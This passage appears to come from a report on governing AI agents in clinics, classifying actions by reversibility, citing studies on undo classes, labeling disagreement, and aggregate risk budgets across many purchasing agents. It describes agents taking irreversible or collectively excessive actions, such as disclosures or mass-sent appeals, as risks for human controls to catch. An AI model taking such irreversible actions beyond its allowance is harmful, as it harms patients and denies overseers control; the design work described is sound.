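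### Actions that can't be undone

Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals' access rules focus on who may see what, but that the greater danger from an agent is "what the agent could break." On this view, access should depend on whether someone can reverse an action, whether it changes a live system, and how far its effects spread before a person notices.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, ranging from those that only read data to those that can't be reversed. An action counts as fully reversible only if the system saved the previous state, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In their file tests, it erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's.

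A clinic could sort its operations like this:

| Operation | Can the clinic undo it? | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a new draft | Yes, by deleting it | The agent |
| Change a note on a claim | Yes, if the old version exists and nobody has acted on the new one | An agent that needs to, with a copy saved first |
| Delete an insurer's letter | Only from a backup | A person |
| Send an appeal | No | A person |

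Classifying operations takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools with AI assistance. When one of them later reviewed 150 of those tools with AI suggestions, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels. A clinic should therefore classify its own few operations rather than rely on a general list.

If Hughes means reversibility to replace limits on reading, that goes too far. Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure to outsiders in the least reversible class, even if the sender later deletes the message, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. An agent that only reads can still cause such a disclosure if its output reaches the wrong person. Waghmare and Sufi add reversibility to other access rules, and a clinic bound by the minimum necessary standard must do the same.

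Checking actions one at a time can still allow too much total risk. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents reacting to the same price alert. Every purchase was within its agent's limit, but the combined risk averaged 2.4 times what the organization would accept. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times that level. Keeping a shared running total and refusing any purchase that would push it over the overall limit prevented this, as long as the system estimated each risk correctly.

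If the clinic ever lets its agents send appeals, it should set a daily limit on the total they send. Otherwise, if a faulty template inserts the wrong patient's history, hundreds of letters could go out before anyone reads one.
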